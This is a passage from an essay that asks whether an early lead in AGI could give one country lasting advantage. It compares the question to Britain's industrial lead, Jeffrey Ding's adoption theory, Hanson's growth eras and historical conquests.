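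Once the restrictions ended, British firms sold complete sets of machinery to foreign mills and often sent engineers to install them. British savers paid for much of the world's railway building. By 1913 they had about £4 billion invested abroad, much of it in countries that competed with British industry or farming. People in Britain made these sales and loans because they profited from them, and Davidson expects AGI to spread through the same commercial pressure.

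Openness helped Britain too. After it adopted free trade in 1846, cheap food and raw materials helped it reach a higher output per head by 1870 than any country except Australia, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). If Britain had kept its machines and money at home, it might have had a larger share of a smaller world economy, and its citizens might have been poorer.

The United States overtook Britain in income per head by the start of the twentieth century. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the American and German advance more to services and the movement of workers out of farming than to any relative gain in manufacturing. It also points out that Britain could borrow foreign technology once it had fallen behind. Britain's lead in income per head lasted roughly a century after industrialisation began, partly because industry grew slowly enough that rivals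 did not have to hurry.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who wrote with Dafoe about the military effects of electricity, thinks inventing a technology first matters less than using it widely. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers and technicians. The usual explanation for economic leadership is that a country dominates a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and takes most of the profits while the industry is young.

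Ding applies this to three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first, he argues, because it had more mechanics who could build and adapt machines, although France had excellent scientists. In the second, an English chemist made the first synthetic dye and German firms came to dominate the dye industry, but the United States rose furthest by using machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products from sewing machines to cars. In the third, the United States stayed ahead of Japan, in his account, by using computers across more of its economy. Many people in the 1980s had expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips.

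The evidence on services and farming fits Ding's general point that leadership comes from many industries at once. It fits his emphasis on machine tools less well, because manufacturing was not where America gained most on Britain. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of engineering skills from that of other American advantages, such as a large market and plentiful land.

If Ding is right about AI, a country whose models are six months behind could still become richer by having its firms adopt AI faster. China's factories would then matter more than when either country reached AGI. But AGI could supply the engineers that his theory treats as scarce. Adoption would still require the slower work of building equipment, changing laws and reorganising firms.

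### Hanson's growth eras

Davidson and Ding both reason from the Industrial Revolution, which is only the latest acceleration in growth. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, adds the earlier eras of foraging and farming. It treats growth as fairly steady within each era and measures foraging-era growth by population.

| Era | Doubling time | Increase in speed over the previous era | Number of doublings |
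|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from about 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry, from a few centuries ago | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 when he wrote |

Each change of era took less time than one doubling in the era before it. Hanson infers that another change could come soon and that the world economy might then double in "a week to a month". His multiples imply a slower doubling time of about three weeks to three months. He expects machines with human-level minds to cause the change, because human time is the one input that is scarce throughout the economy. Even at one doubling a month, the economy of a country that started six months before its rivals would have grown 64-fold by the time they began.

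Hanson has also argued that later transitions spread their gains more widely. Early farmers displaced many foragers and multiplied until they made up most of the world's population. Industrial countries traded with the rest of the world, which could copy their methods and eventually grow too. If the pattern continues, followers should do better after AGI than they did in earlier transitions.

Three eras, with only two transitions between them, are weak evidence for this trend. *Outside View of Singularity* counts perhaps four transitions by including the first animal brains and the first humans, but those are almost no help in understanding competition between states. The gains from industry also took more than a century to reach most people, and colonial rule delayed them in many places. They spread partly because industrial countries needed foreign cotton, labour and customers. A leader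 with AGI and enough robots might need much less from anyone else, in which case the trend could reverse.

Hanson's eras are open to dispute. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using figures from the economist Brad DeLong, whose work Hanson also uses. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like gradual acceleration than a jump from one steady rate to another, so it would fit Davidson's equation better than Hanson's eras. But the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took longer. Growth has therefore not accelerated for half a century, and AGI would have to restart either pattern.

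### The five questions

The same five questions apply to these cases as to the atomic bomb. The Spanish column covers Mexico and Peru only.

| Question | Spanish conquests | First Opium War | Britain's industrial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the lead last? | Long enough to take each capital within about two years | Decades in China, where the navy modernised slowly | Roughly a century in income per head |
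| Did it reproduce itself? | Partly: silver and new allies supported further expeditions | Partly: victory brought ports and money | Yes, but slowly, as machines helped to make machines |
| How many people did it take? | Hundreds of Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies | Under 20,000 to win, since Britain did not try to rule | Millions of workers |
| How easily could others copy it? | Horses and guns fairly easily, immunity not at all | Japan took about 50 years | Emigrants, exported machines and loans spread it |
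| Could rivals see it coming? | They saw the Spaniards but misjudged their aims | China knew British traders but not their steamships | Yes, for decades |

AGI might combine the most dangerous features of the cases in the table. It could reproduce itself as British industry did, but in months or years instead of generations, and the leader might need only as many loyal people as Cortés had Spaniards. No country in these cases had both advantages. The factors least favourable to the leader are that rivals could copy its technology and would have warning. American and Chinese laboratories already study each other's models, and each government is watching for signs that the other is about to pull ahead. The Aztecs, by contrast, had about two years between Cortés's landing and the final siege, and spent the first unsure whether he was an enemy.
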